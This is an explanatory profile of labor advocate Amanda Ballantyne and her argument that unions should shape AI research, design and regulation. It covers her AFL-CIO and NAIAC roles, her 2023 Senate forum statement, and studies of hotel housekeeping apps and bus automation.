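# Amanda Ballantyne on workers' say in how AI is designed, used and regulated

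## Ballantyne's career and public roles

Amanda Ballantyne is an American lawyer and labor advocate who works on how artificial intelligence and other new technologies affect working people. She ran the Technology Institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of labor unions in the United States, from January 2021 until sometime in 2025. In 2022 the Department of Commerce appointed her to a committee that advises the president on AI. She argues that workers, through their unions, should help decide what AI researchers study, how companies build AI systems, how employers introduce them at work and how governments regulate them. She made this argument to the Senate in October 2023, and the AFL-CIO's agreement with Microsoft is one attempt to put part of it into practice.

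### From small businesses to the AFL-CIO

Ballantyne earned a degree in government from Smith College in 2002 and a law degree from the University of Washington in 2012. Those dates come from InfluenceWatch, a website that publishes mostly critical profiles of progressive organizations and people. Early in her career she worked for the consumer group Public Citizen and the media-policy group Free Press. She had also worked in the labor movement before joining the AFL-CIO, as an organizer and policy analyst for two large unions, the Communications Workers of America (CWA) and the Service Employees International Union.

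In between, she spent seven years working with small employers. In the fall of 2013 she became executive director of the Business Education Fund, whose main program was the Main Street Alliance, a national network of small-business owners that campaigned on economic, labor and immigration policy. She set its strategy and oversaw its field offices. During the COVID-19 pandemic, InfluenceWatch reports, she criticized the Paycheck Protection Program, the federal loan program for small firms, for favoring "well-connected, well-banked businesses" over small and minority-owned ones. She praised a rival bill that aimed its relief at the smallest firms. She later made a somewhat similar argument about AI, that public money and public rules tend to serve the people who are involved when officials draw them up.

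On January 11, 2021 the AFL-CIO announced that it had hired her to launch and lead its new Technology Institute.

### The federation and its institute

The AFL-CIO is a federation of unions. Its member unions sign up workers and negotiate with employers, while the federation lobbies, coordinates and supports them. In October 2025 the AFL-CIO said it had 63 unions and nearly 15 million workers. It has little direct power over what happens in any one warehouse or hotel, but it can provide its unions with research and training and speak for them in Washington, as the Technology Institute does.

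The AFL-CIO's Commission on the Future of Work and Unions, a group of union leaders, proposed the AFL-CIO Technology Institute in 2019 as one of its core recommendations. The nonprofit's job advertisement, *Communications Manager*, gives the institute's purpose as bringing "the voices of working people and unions into technology development and innovation policy." When the institute opened, *AFL-CIO Launches Tech Unit To Navigate Changing Workplace* (Campbell, 2021) described much the same aim, giving workers more say in how automation and AI affect their jobs.

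Mashable reported in February 2021 that the AFL-CIO meant the new think tank partly to help employees of large technology companies organize. More than 5,800 workers at an Amazon warehouse in Alabama were then starting to vote on whether to unionize. "Now it's our turn to be a disruptor," said Liz Shuler, then the federation's second-ranking officer and later its president. According to InfluenceWatch, the institute under Ballantyne also supported a $15 minimum wage and the PRO Act, a bill to make it easier to form unions.

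The institute's research should be weighed as the work of an interested party, which the institute has never pretended not to be. When it advertised for Ballantyne's successor, in the AFL-CIO Technology Institute's *Executive Director*, it asked for someone "highly motivated by the goals of the labor movement." That does not make its findings wrong, but a reader should want to see the underlying studies.

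Much of the institute's day-to-day work was education. Thomas Kochan, an employment relations specialist and professor at MIT Sloan, partnered with the institute to plan an online class for September 2022 that would train labor representatives to negotiate about technology. The institute also runs an annual conference on labor, innovation and technology. Its funding came partly from foundations. In July 2022 the Ford Foundation gave $250,000 toward its core costs and the start of its research on how technology affects different occupations, according to InfluenceWatch. The grant went through the Working for America Institute, the AFL-CIO's body for apprenticeships and job training, which Ballantyne began to direct that same month while keeping her existing post.

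### Worker voice and collective bargaining

*Worker voice*, a central term in Ballantyne's argument, means workers' ability to influence decisions about their work, usually through a union. The term covers staff surveys, seats on design teams and signed contracts, though an employer can ignore a survey but is legally bound by a contract.

*Collective bargaining* is negotiation between a union and an employer over pay and working conditions, which can include the use of technology. In most of the American private sector, when a majority of a defined group of employees choose a union, it represents the whole group. The law then requires the employer to negotiate in good faith over wages, hours and conditions, but neither side has to agree. Any agreement they reach becomes an enforceable contract. It might require advance notice of a new system or pay for retraining, or limit the use of the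 system's data to discipline workers.

Bargaining of this sort tends to come late. By the time a union discusses a scheduling program, a vendor has designed it and the employer has often bought it, so the talks are about softening its effects. Ballantyne wants workers involved much earlier. In "Crafting an Innovation Ecosystem That Works for Working People", published in the *New England Journal of Public Policy*, Ballantyne, Woodall and colleagues (2022) grant that new technology can make work safer, take over physical or repetitive tasks and create new kinds of jobs. They add that it can also put people out of work and reduce the skill in the jobs that remain. Some of the choices that determine which outcome occurs are made in the laboratory, well before contract negotiations begin, so it matters a good deal who influences them.

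She later joined Jodi Forlizzi and Crystal Weise in similarly calling for putting workers first in the development of emerging technologies. Shuler and Shalin Jyotishi of the think tank New America replied in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. According to New America's *Worker Voice and Emerging Technology Development* (2025), Jyotishi's contribution focused on policies and pilot projects that would get researchers, technologists, workers and unions to work together. It was a friendly response that addressed the proposal's weak point, which is how to carry it out.

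Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union. Giving workers a say in AI through unions therefore leaves out most of the workforce, unless organizing expands or the law gives other workers a comparable right.

### The National AI Advisory Committee

The National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) is a group of outside experts who advise the president and the federal AI office. The Department of Commerce set it up in late 2021 to make recommendations on subjects including American competitiveness in AI, the state of the science and the AI workforce. The secretary of commerce appoints the members. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the department named 27 members in April 2022, and the committee first met on May 4.

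Ballantyne was in that first group. The list published by NIST, the federal standards agency, also included James Manyika of Google, who was vice chair; Jack Clark of Anthropic; and Sayan Chakraborty of Workday, which sells personnel software to employers. Other members came from universities and civil society. The committee can only advise the government.

At the committee's first meeting, its chair, Miriam Vogel, announced five working groups, and each member was to serve on two. Ballantyne's biographies mention the committee but not her groups, so it is plausible but unconfirmed that she worked on employment.

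The committee delivered its first annual report in 2023. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report* lists support for the American workforce among the report's main subjects, together with trustworthy AI, research and international cooperation. A later summary of the committee's impact, NAIAC (2024), gives more concrete examples of workforce advice, including recruiting and developing AI talent inside the federal government and creating clearer immigration routes for AI experts. Both proposals concern the supply of specialists and would not give a call-center worker or a nurse any influence over the software an employer installs. Ballantyne's work has focused on that influence.

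That gap is a good reason to keep the committee's advice separate from her own views. NAIAC's reports are joint documents from a body that included technology executives, academics and advocates, so a member's name at the front does not show that the member would have written each recommendation or thought it sufficient. The committee's first-year report had a section for members' individual perspectives, and the introduction to one joint submission, which Data & Society's *Member Perspective* reprints, stresses that the submission's views do not represent the committee as a whole. The same caution applies to subjects far from labor. For example, the committee's October 2023 statement on AI and existential risk should not be cited as Ballantyne's opinion.

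In May 2024, NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) still listed Ballantyne as a member and as director of the Technology Institute. An archive list of the committee's documents, NAIAC (2025), dates from January 2025 and includes proceedings on AI, civil society and human rights from October 2024. It is unclear when her term ended and whether the committee has done any work since then.

### Congress and the White House

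Data & Society, a research institute that Ballantyne advises, says in a biography on its website, *Amanda Ballantyne*, that she has "testified before Congress" and taken part in several of the Senate's AI Insight Forums. Senators held these meetings in late 2023, separately from ordinary committee hearings, to hear from invited experts before drafting legislation. The biography does not give the name, date or subject of the hearing at which she testified, so the testimony could just as easily date from her small-business years as from her work on AI.

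Two Senate events are easy to confuse with it. One was a briefing on AI and automated management that Senators Bob Casey and Bernie Sanders hosted for colleagues and staff. A photograph in NABET-CWA's *CWAer Brings AI Expertise to Senate Briefing* shows Ballantyne there with Jeanna Schow, a CWA local officer from Idaho with 23 years' experience of call-center technology. The caption uses the word "testifies," although the event was a briefing. Schow told the audience that constant monitoring had made the job more stressful and that the software penalized workers whose pronunciation it did not recognize.

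The other event was a formal hearing on September 25, 2024, about preparing workers for AI. The transcript, the Senate HELP Committee's *Reading the Room* (2025), lists four witnesses: a human-resources director, LinkedIn's chief economist and representatives of two AI education groups. Ballantyne was not a witness, but Senator John Hickenlooper, who chaired the session, entered her institute's statement into the record. He described it as being about partnerships and the importance of workers' voices as training expands.

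She also had some access to the executive branch. In July 2023 she took part in a White House session with union leaders, and her Data & Society biography describes close work with the White House and federal agencies on technology regulation and workforce policy. The effect of this access is hard to evaluate because there is little record of whether a meeting led anyone to change a policy.

### Leaving the institute

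Ballantyne left the Technology Institute in 2025, between that year's labor and technology summit and mid-October. The summit program, SAG-AFTRA's *Building a Ground Game* (2025), lists her as the institute's executive director and as moderator of a panel of state labor leaders. On October 15, 2025, the AFL-CIO's announcement of its AI principles, the Workers First Initiative on AI, quoted Ed Wytkind as the institute's interim executive director. Ballantyne had probably left, or said she was leaving, by early September, because the AFL-CIO Working for America Institute, where she was also executive director, was advertising that post by late summer, with applications due by September 7. Owen Herrnstadt became interim head of the Working for America Institute.

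Wytkind had helped manage the commission that proposed the Technology Institute, and he was one of Ballantyne's co-authors on the 2022 article. The institute chose a permanent successor from outside, Lauren McFerran, as Smith (2026) reported on February 23 in *Former NLRB Chairman Joins AFL-CIO Tech Institute*. McFerran had chaired the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the law on unions and bargaining in most of the private sector.

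The institute and the federation have kept publishing on the same themes since Ballantyne left. At the October 2025 launch, Lorena Gonzalez, who leads California's labor federation, called unregulated AI "an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity." The institute has since joined the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement, in a series of policy briefs, including one on strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI. Ballantyne may well agree with much of this, but other people took these positions.

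She is now Senior Fellow for Workers and Technology at New America, according to its page *Amanda Ballantyne*. Several online biographies still call her the institute's director, including those from the AFL-CIO Working for America Institute and the Shanker Institute. Both are undated, so neither is evidence that she still holds the job. Data & Society has updated the heading on its page to "Senior Fellow, New America" but left the old text underneath, which says she directs both AFL-CIO institutes.

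## The October 2023 statement to the Senate

Ballantyne made her case to the Senate on October 24, 2023, in a written statement for the second of nine AI Insight Forums. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, started the series because he thought ordinary committee hearings were not enough to deal with AI. He hosted it with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. More than 150 experts took part, according to *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024).

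### A private meeting about innovation

The forums took place behind closed doors. More than sixty-five senators came to the first, in September, to hear Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and other executives, but the senators could not ask questions and the press could not attend. Senator Elizabeth Warren called this a "terrible precedent" (Miller, 2023, *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*).

The October meeting, on innovation, was shorter and drew less attention. The guest list in Axios' *Exclusive details on Schumer's next AI forum* (2023) included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and John Doerr, Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, the economist Tyler Cowen and Derrick Johnson of the NAACP. Forlizzi (2023), a professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, also addressed the meeting in *Statement to the US Senate*. The Senate AI Working Group's *AI roadmap* lists 21 participants,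 and Ballantyne is the only one from a labor organization.

A forum on the workforce followed on November 1, and five of its 15 participants were union representatives. In *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks*, Schumer (2023) told the group they would discuss job loss and workplace surveillance. Ballantyne was not there, but the innovation session arguably suited her better because much of its discussion concerned what research the government should fund, and she wanted workers involved at that stage.

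A forum statement is a weaker record than testimony. Senator Schumer's office published Ballantyne's text in *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, but there is no public transcript of the discussion. By contrast, *Senate Hearing 118-600*, the Senate's record of an AI hearing held the month before, includes prepared statements, letters from outsiders and the witnesses' answers to senators' written questions. The public record of the forum therefore shows what Ballantyne submitted, but not whether Andreessen disputed it or how she replied.

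Ballantyne's Data & Society biography says she attended "multiple" forums, and the official lists confirm two, in October and on December 6. The lists show at least five people who attended more than one, including Ballantyne, although Miller's tracker describes Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of only two speakers who did. The December forum dealt with what Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, called long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios." *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Schumer's office, includes nothing from her, so the October text is the better guide to what she told senators. Neither forum was a hearing, and neither explains the biography's separate claim that she testified before Congress.

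### The argument for worker voice

Ballantyne starts from the idea that technology results from choices about which research to fund, what a program should measure and whether the person using it can overrule it. She developed the point with Forlizzi and Crystal Weise in "A Vision for Centering Workers in Technology Development" (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024). They note that American taxpayers spent an estimated $200 billion on research and development in 2022, including $1.75 billion on AI outside defense. They argue that workers help pay for this research but seldom have any part in it.

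The premise that people could build AI to workers' advantage is respectable economics. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) takes up the same possibility. It is less clear how much freedom any one company has, since an employer that passes up a cheaper system may lose business to a rival that buys it. Public research money is also small compared with what private firms spend on AI, so influence over grants would affect only some of the choices that matter.

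She next claims that workers know things about their jobs that designers do not. Her main evidence comes from studies of bus drivers and hotel housekeepers, who described parts of their work that automated systems missed or handled badly. This is the easiest part of her argument to accept, because most people who have had software imposed on them at work could give an example.

She then argues that leaving workers out produces worse tools and greater inequality. The Issues in Science and Technology article describes hospitals that used remote monitoring equipment to replace skilled nurses with less-skilled staff. It also cites a study of industrial robots covering 14 industries and 16 years. Workers with some control over the robots reported a greater sense of agency and competence, and felt closer to their colleagues, than workers in less operational roles. This evidence is only suggestive,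 because controlling a robot during a shift is different from having a say in its design, and employers may give the controls to people who already have better jobs.

Worse tools and greater inequality are two problems that call for different remedies. If a scheduling program wastes time because nobody asked the housekeepers how they work, the employer loses money too, so it has its own reason to ask them, even without a union. But a program can do exactly what the employer wants and still make the job harder or worse paid. Asking workers for their opinions will not fix this if the employer can ignore the answers. Worker voice is therefore much easier to defend as a source of information than as a form of power, and Ballantyne needs to defend it as both.

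Ballantyne therefore concludes that only unions have the power and the focus to represent workers. An employee who objects alone is easy to overrule, and a civil-rights or consumer group has other causes. A union can negotiate a contract and enforce it. Others in the labor movement say much the same. Ben Begleiter of the hotel workers' union UNITE HERE told Miller that union representation was "the best – and perhaps the only way" to include workers' voices.

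This is roughly true of the United States, but not of every country. In Germany, employees can elect works councils, which are legally separate from unions and have a right to a say over technology that monitors staff. Similar councils would be difficult to set up in the United States, because labor law forbids employers to dominate or support bodies that deal with them on employees' behalf. Congress could change that law, so the unions' special position is partly the result of a policy choice.

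### Trade, electricity and the telephone

Ballantyne cites trade with China as a warning, saying it eliminated 3.7 million American jobs. The number matches a 2020 estimate for 2001 to 2018 by the Economic Policy Institute, a labor-aligned think tank. Its researchers calculated how many jobs it would have taken to produce the goods behind the growing trade deficit, and counted those jobs as displaced. This simple method tends to give a high estimate, because some of those goods would otherwise have come from other countries and some of the workers found other jobs.

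Other economists get lower figures. In *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s*, Acemoglu, Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Price (2016) compared industries that faced more and less Chinese competition and estimated losses of 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, including the effects on suppliers and local economies. In *Trade and Labor Market Dynamics*, Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro (2019) used a model in which workers can move and businesses benefit from cheaper materials. They attributed about 550,000 lost manufacturing jobs to China between 2000 and 2007, and found that the country as a whole gained slightly. These studies cover different years and different sets of jobs, so a simple average of their estimates would be misleading. But 3.7 million is at the top of the range, and Ballantyne's point would hold with a smaller number, since even the economists who find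 an overall gain agree that some places did much worse than others.

Others made the same comparison, including Schumer, who called globalization "a good cautionary tale" and said Congress had been far too slow to help the people it hurt. The lesson for worker voice is less clear. The AFL-CIO campaigned against the 2000 law that normalized trade with China, and lost. Workers had a voice in that debate but not enough power to change the result. This fits Ballantyne's claim that consultation is not enough, but it gives little reason to think that involving unions earlier would have saved the jobs.

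It also gives only a rough idea of how many jobs AI might eliminate. The 2024 article warns of significant job losses and cites a Census Bureau analysis in which nearly 30% of workers, and more than half of those in manufacturing, were exposed to technologies that automate tasks. The analysis used data from 2019, before ChatGPT was released, and a worker can be exposed to a technology without losing a job to it.

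Electrification is one of her hopeful examples. In the Issues in Science and Technology article, she and her co-authors say that unions made electrical infrastructure much safer and more efficient, and that the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers helped shape policies and standards at the Tennessee Valley Authority. The authority, a federal power company that Congress created in 1933, did work closely with unions, and in 1940 it signed a general agreement with a council of craft unions. But other groups also influenced safety. Electrical, insurance and architectural groups had produced the first National Electrical Code in 1897, and it is hard to say how much of the later improvement in safety was due to organized labor.

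In the Tennessee Valley example, however, craft unions helped the authority keep most Black workers out of skilled jobs, according to Nancy Grant's *TVA and Black Americans* (1990). Those unions had a real say in electrification but used it mainly for the workers they admitted. Today's unions are very different, but anyone who wants to speak for workers as a whole should address this history.

The 2024 article adds an example from the telephone industry, where operators in the 1940s wrote out billing records by hand. According to the article, automatic billing with punch cards did not displace the operators, because the unions and the industry trained them to use the new machines. That may well be true, but the change in billing was a small part of what happened to telephone operators.

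Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied the switch to dial telephones in American cities between 1920 and 1940. Operating a switchboard had been one of the most common jobs for young women. Ten years after a city switched to dialing, its former operators were more likely than similar women elsewhere to have lower-paid work or no job. Younger women did better because growth in secretarial and restaurant work made up for the lost openings. Automation continued with automatic billing, which recorded the details of long-distance calls so that customers could dial them themselves, as some began to do in 1951. Retraining helped operators through one change, but the occupation later all but disappeared. The example is better evidence for training programs than for the idea that worker involvement can redirect a technology.

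### Who the unions speak for

The most obvious objection to relying on unions is that most workers do not belong to one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 14.3 million union members in 2024, or 9.9% of wage and salary workers. The rate was 32.2% in government but 5.9% in the private sector, where most disputes over workplace AI will arise. According to the Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance*, Kinder, Muro and Briggs of the Brookings Institution say that AI is advancing fastest where workers have the least power, which they call the "Great Mismatch."

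Supporters reply that low membership partly reflects the obstacles to joining. In *Take the mic worker voice* (2025), TechEquity blames both labor laws that favor employers and the resources that employers and technology firms can use. There is also evidence of unmet demand. In a 2017 survey by Thomas Kochan and colleagues at MIT, nearly half of workers without a union said they would vote for one. Ryan (2026), in *New Data Shows High Trust In Unions On AI, AFL-CIO Says*, reported that workers trust unions more than either political party to push for AI policies that protect them, though this finding warrants some caution because the AFL-CIO released the data.

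All this shows that many people would like a union, but wanting one does not help them until they have it. Some benefits could still reach workers without a union. If union housekeepers persuade a software company to fix its product, non-union hotels may also get the better version, though their staff would still have no contract to stop a manager from misusing it.

Disagreements among unions have also become easier to see since Ballantyne left the AFL-CIO. Tech Policy Press' *How major labor unions are positioning on AI* found the federation more hopeful about AI than labor critics who see it as one more excuse to cut costs. Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers, has compared AI to NAFTA. In remarks that the Miami Herald published, he said AI would be "a nonstarter" if its purpose was to eliminate the jobs that trade had spared. Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, urged workers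 to seek protections in their contracts and in federal law.

Data centers divide the movement more sharply. Shapero reported in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* that Fain, Shuler and the heads of the two big teachers' unions joined Senator Bernie Sanders at a press conference on the risks of AI. Sanders wants a moratorium on building data centers, though the union leaders who appeared with him do not necessarily support one. Construction unions have generally welcomed the projects, which provide well-paid work for electricians and pipefitters, but a call-center worker may fear the systems that will run in those buildings. Both kinds of worker can be loyal union members, so a federation has no single workers' view to present in Washington.

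This matters less for bargaining than it seems, because each union negotiates for its own members, and electricians and call-center workers can sign quite different contracts. It is a bigger problem for Ballantyne's proposals about research and regulation, where someone has to represent workers in general. She has a good argument for including unions there, but a weaker one for making them workers' only representatives.

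### Whether a shared decision is a slower one

The other main objection is that rules could delay adoption. Robert Atkinson, who heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argued at the workforce forum that job losses from AI would be very manageable and that automation was critical to raising wages. If ITIF's *Top 10 Things I Disagreed With in the US Senate AI Insight* (2023) is right about this, any such delay costs workers money. American Compass, a conservative think tank sympathetic to labor, faults the bargaining system because American unions usually negotiate with one company at a time, while a new technology tends to affect a whole industry. A unionized company fears that a deal will leave it behind its competitors, and many unions, with little influence over what comes next, become "reflexively hostile to new technology."

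The Trades Union Congress (TUC), Britain's union federation, points out that the Nordic countries have some of the highest rates of AI adoption, and argues that workers there are more open to the technology because they have more power over it. This counts against the idea that strong unions must block AI. But Nordic countries are also rich and highly educated, with generous support for people who lose their jobs, so the unions may not be the reason. Nordic unions also bargain across whole sectors, which American Compass says the United States lacks.

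*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) offers better evidence, from Germany. It uses a 1994 reform that freed newly formed stock corporations from having to give a third of their board seats to workers' representatives. Companies still bound by the rule invested no less than the others, and perhaps somewhat more, but did not pay higher wages. The study predates modern AI, and a minority of board seats gives workers less power than a veto over new software would. Still, it suggests that employers' fear of delay is overdone and that supporters may expect too much from board representation.

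Ballantyne's position seems to have changed little, at least through 2024. The article with Forlizzi and Weise makes the same case as the Senate statement, with more attention to publicly funded research and winning public trust. It does not show what she thinks now, after two years in which AI has become far more capable. New America's *Working People Need Standing to Shape the AI Economy* (2026) calls for money and organizing to bring worker and community organizations, a broader group than unions alone, into important decisions. Ballantyne is a fellow at New America, but it is unclear whether she wrote it.

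## Bus drivers, hotel housekeepers and management by software

*Algorithmic management* is the use of software to assign, schedule, evaluate or discipline workers. *Workplace surveillance* is an employer's electronic monitoring of workers' activity, location, output or communications. The two often occur together, because software that assigns tasks needs data on when workers finish them.

In their Issues in Science and Technology article, Ballantyne, Forlizzi and Weise blame technology that employers introduce without consulting workers for loss of autonomy and job satisfaction, worse health and safety, economic insecurity and wider inequality, including racial inequality. They also say that badly designed task software can make people less efficient. Ballantyne worries that surveillance discourages workers from organizing, and cites a 2022 federal labor board memo on the subject.

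Her remedy is *worker-centered R&D*, meaning research and development in which workers, through their unions, help choose the questions and shape the designs. The hotel and bus studies are her main examples.

The research on these harms is uneven, though it is fairly good on how common the software is. Goldman (2026), in *Testimony of Tanya L. Goldman*, told a House subcommittee that 90% of American employers in an OECD survey reported using algorithmic management, but that figure doesn't measure harm. On injuries, she said that federal safety inspectors cited Amazon after a worker linked muscle and joint problems to the processing speed at his site. That is evidence about the pace of work, but a supervisor with a stopwatch can also set a dangerous pace. Goldman also said that constant surveillance causes anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts. Surveys have trouble showing cause, since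 employers may watch people most closely in jobs that were already stressful.

Less is known about hotels. The Russell Sage Foundation says there is limited research on how the software is used and how it affects housekeepers' jobs. It awarded members of the hotel research team $75,000 for interviews and a national survey.

### How the app orders a housekeeper's day

In *Designing for Wellbeing*, Spektor, Fox and colleagues (2023) studied an app that many hotels use to manage housekeeping, which they gave the pseudonym UpKeep. The researchers came from Carnegie Mellon, five other universities and the union UNITE HERE. Between 2020 and 2022 they worked with 75 housekeepers, all women and union members. They held three 90-minute workshops with a total of 69 of these housekeepers, and also conducted interviews. Five housekeepers who knew the app well then took part in two one-hour design sessions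 each.

Before UpKeep, a housekeeper got a paper list in the morning and cleaned the rooms in whatever order she liked. Some changed the linens in every room first and then went back for the bathrooms. The app ranks rooms by how soon the hotel wants them back, so it may put a VIP's room first wherever it is in the building. Most participants worked in hotels where they could not change the order. In the strictest setup, the app showed one room at a time, so a housekeeper could not see which rooms she had for the rest of the day.

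The ranking doesn't account for how far a housekeeper has to walk. One housekeeper described getting a backache from pushing a full cart around the hotel, and Spektor and colleagues put the cart's weight at 400 pounds, twice the figure in Ballantyne's article. The app also takes little account of how much work each room needs. A room that a guest has just left needs more cleaning than one where the guest is staying on, and it needs far more if nobody has cleaned it for four days. The app also doesn't record when a guest stops a housekeeper in the corridor to ask for towels.

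Union contracts make up for some of this. Many hotels assign each room a number of credits and cap a day's total, with extra allowances for checkouts, very dirty rooms or moving between floors. These rules limit the total work but do not put the rooms in a sensible order.

In this invented example, a housekeeper has six rooms to clean, two each on the fourth, seventh and ninth floors. Room 901 is for a VIP, and room 405 is for a guest who will arrive early. Each room takes 30 minutes to clean, and the times below leave out travel.

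| How the rooms are ordered | Sequence | Floor changes | Floors traveled | Room 405 ready after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By guest priority | 901, 405, 708, 401, 906, 702 | 5 | 18 | 60 minutes |
| By location, from the top down | 901, 906, 708, 702, 405, 401 | 2 | 5 | 150 minutes |
| By a housekeeper weighing both | 901, 906, 405, 401, 708, 702 | 2 | 8 | 90 minutes |

The priority order gets the early guest into a room soonest, but it requires three extra trips with a heavy cart, and the time those trips take would reduce the hotel's gain. A housekeeper who knows both the building and the arrivals can find the third order without much trouble, but she cannot use it if the app makes her follow the first.

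The app also helped housekeepers. They could report missing linens by message instead of running between closets, and some used its credit count to show that a supervisor had given them too much work. *From Rhythms to Stop, Drop and Roll* (2025), a conference paper on hotel housekeeping, argues that the software's effect on workers' discretion depends on where in the job it intervenes, how unpredictable the tasks are and how often they come up.

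### What the housekeepers proposed

Everyone in the design sessions wanted to choose the order in which she cleaned rooms. They also suggested that the app show the likely travel time to each room and the number of days since its last cleaning, and that supervisors attach a short explanation to a rush job. One participant asked whether software could stop managers from breaking her contract. The researchers mocked up a screen on which the "assign room" button goes gray once a housekeeper has reached her limit.

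Participants dropped one of their own ideas, a button for refusing an assignment. When they saw it on screen, they said they could not use it without risking their jobs, and that the refused room would just go to a colleague. This illustrates how little a design can do about an employer's power over workers. The participants were union members, many of them shop stewards or organizers, and non-union housekeepers would be even less likely to use the button.

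A log of extra work could help a housekeeper win a grievance, but it could also show a manager where she had been and for how long.

This study cannot reliably estimate how many housekeepers dislike such apps, because the union recruited the participants, and most of them were active in workplace campaigns and unusually good with the software. Such a sample is well suited to finding faults, which was the study's purpose. The pandemic kept the researchers out of the hotels, so they could not tell whether some complaints came from the app or from poor training. Proof News' *More Stress, Fewer Breaks* quotes two housekeepers who found a similar app intrusive and a third who liked having her list and her supervisor on one screen.

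### Did any hotel change?

Some hotels did, though apparently because of bargaining rather than the design sessions. Proof News describes a dispute in Las Vegas over HotSOS Housekeeping, an app that also ranks rooms using guest data and may or may not be the one the researchers studied. The Culinary Union raised the matter with the largest employers on the Strip in 2019, before the university team began its workshops. Housekeepers went to about a dozen meetings with management to explain how the app sent them back and forth across the hotel. In late 2022 the employers agreed to keep workers mostly near their usual rooms and let them choose the cleaning order. The union also got the app's GPS tracking turned off, but the app still times each room.

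UNITE HERE locals in other cities have since used the Las Vegas language as a starting point. This is better evidence for Ballantyne's belief in contracts than for her belief in research partnerships, because the workers already knew what was wrong and needed an employer that had to listen.

*Working Together* (Spektor, Fox and colleagues, 2025) shows how such a contract works in practice. The researchers spent three days in May 2023 at a unionized West Coast hotel and interviewed 60 people, including 37 housekeepers and several managers. The union contract guarantees housekeepers the right to choose the order in which they clean their rooms. The hotel gives every room the same priority, and a housekeeper taps "come back later" until she reaches the one she wants. The 2023 paper described self-ordering as a feature that most hotels left turned off, but the 2025 paper calls it a workaround,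 so it is unclear how much the vendor would have to build to support it.

Experienced housekeepers used this freedom to plan their routes and respond to guests. But supervisors insisted that they log each room as they finished it, because guests might be waiting. Some found it hard to type in English with wet or gloved hands, and one listed her rooms on paper after her phone died. Still, the app collected less data than warehouse systems do, and the researchers heard of no manager using it to discipline anyone.

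Neither paper compares results such as rooms cleaned, injuries or staff turnover before and after a change. The 2025 paper states that it did not test cause and effect or make quantitative measurements. The app's vendor, Amadeus, claims that HotSOS raised productivity "by double digits" and saves hotels $166 per room per year, while the Culinary Union says the zigzagging wasted time. They could both be right if the app gets rooms back to guests sooner but makes housekeepers walk farther. The Las Vegas agreements were a good chance to find out by comparing the same hotels' records from before and after 2022.

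Ben Begleiter, a co-author of both papers, works for UNITE HERE, and Forlizzi advises the AFL-CIO Technology Institute. These union ties probably explain why housekeepers talked to the team at all, but someone with no stake in the results should do the measuring.

### What bus drivers do besides drive

In the bus study, Carnegie Mellon researchers worked with the Amalgamated Transit Union, the Transport Workers Union and the Technology Institute to examine what happens to transit jobs as vehicles become more automated. Fox, Martelaro and colleagues (2022) first reviewed the technology and existing trials, then wrote a policy paper, and finally held eight focus groups with drivers from transit agencies around the country. Their report, *Designing the Future of Transit Work*, does not give the number of drivers.

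Ballantyne cites the policy paper, *How to Make Sense of Bus Transit Automation* (2022). She and her co-authors say it concludes that automation "cannot replace" drivers' many roles. In the paper's summary, Martelaro, Fox and colleagues are more cautious, finding it "highly likely" that buses and vans will go on needing skilled operators. Ballantyne's article also presents the paper as a result of drivers sharing their expertise. The drivers' accounts fit its conclusion, but they were not the basis for it, because the focus groups came after the paper.

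According to the paper, sensors have trouble in rain and snow, and software may misread a police officer's hand signals. Partial automation adds a less obvious problem, because the human takes over only in the hard moments, and research on drivers finds that people react more slowly the longer they have been disengaged. In Las Vegas in 2017, a truck backed into an automated shuttle that had stopped for it. The attendant, who had three years' experience driving full-size buses, hit the emergency button but had no time to switch to manual control and move the shuttle out of the way.

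Drivers in the focus groups described their work with passengers, which included helping disabled people board, judging whether somebody was ill and stepping in when passengers fought. Several said nobody had taught them this part of the job. They liked navigation aids and equipment that reduced the physical work of helping disabled people, but complained of poor training and less contact with passengers.

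In a later yearlong diary study in the United States and Canada, several drivers reported that their lane-keeping alerts beeped constantly because the system was badly calibrated for a vehicle as wide as a bus, so they switched it off. Worker involvement should catch this kind of fault. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Partner with Mass Transit Operators for Better Technology*, the team hopes to develop better tools, including an app for disabled passengers to ask for help before boarding. *Co-Designing Safety-Enhancing ADAS with Transit Operators* (2024) continues that work on driver-assistance systems. The outcomes listed in the 2022 project report include a panel at the AFL-CIO's convention and plenty of press coverage, but no changes to buses.

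### Robotaxis since 2024

In 2024, Ballantyne and her co-authors used robotaxis as an example of what happens when companies leave workers out. They wrote that robotaxis had disrupted traffic, blocked emergency crews and dragged a pedestrian, and that professional drivers could have warned against vehicles that "lack the capacity to respond safely" on unpredictable streets. The robotaxi that dragged the pedestrian belonged to Cruise, a General Motors company that has since left the robotaxi business.

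This has not held up well as a general claim about safety. Safety data from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, show that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in comparable conditions. The cars carry passengers on city streets, among the pedestrians and cyclists that the bus researchers worried about.

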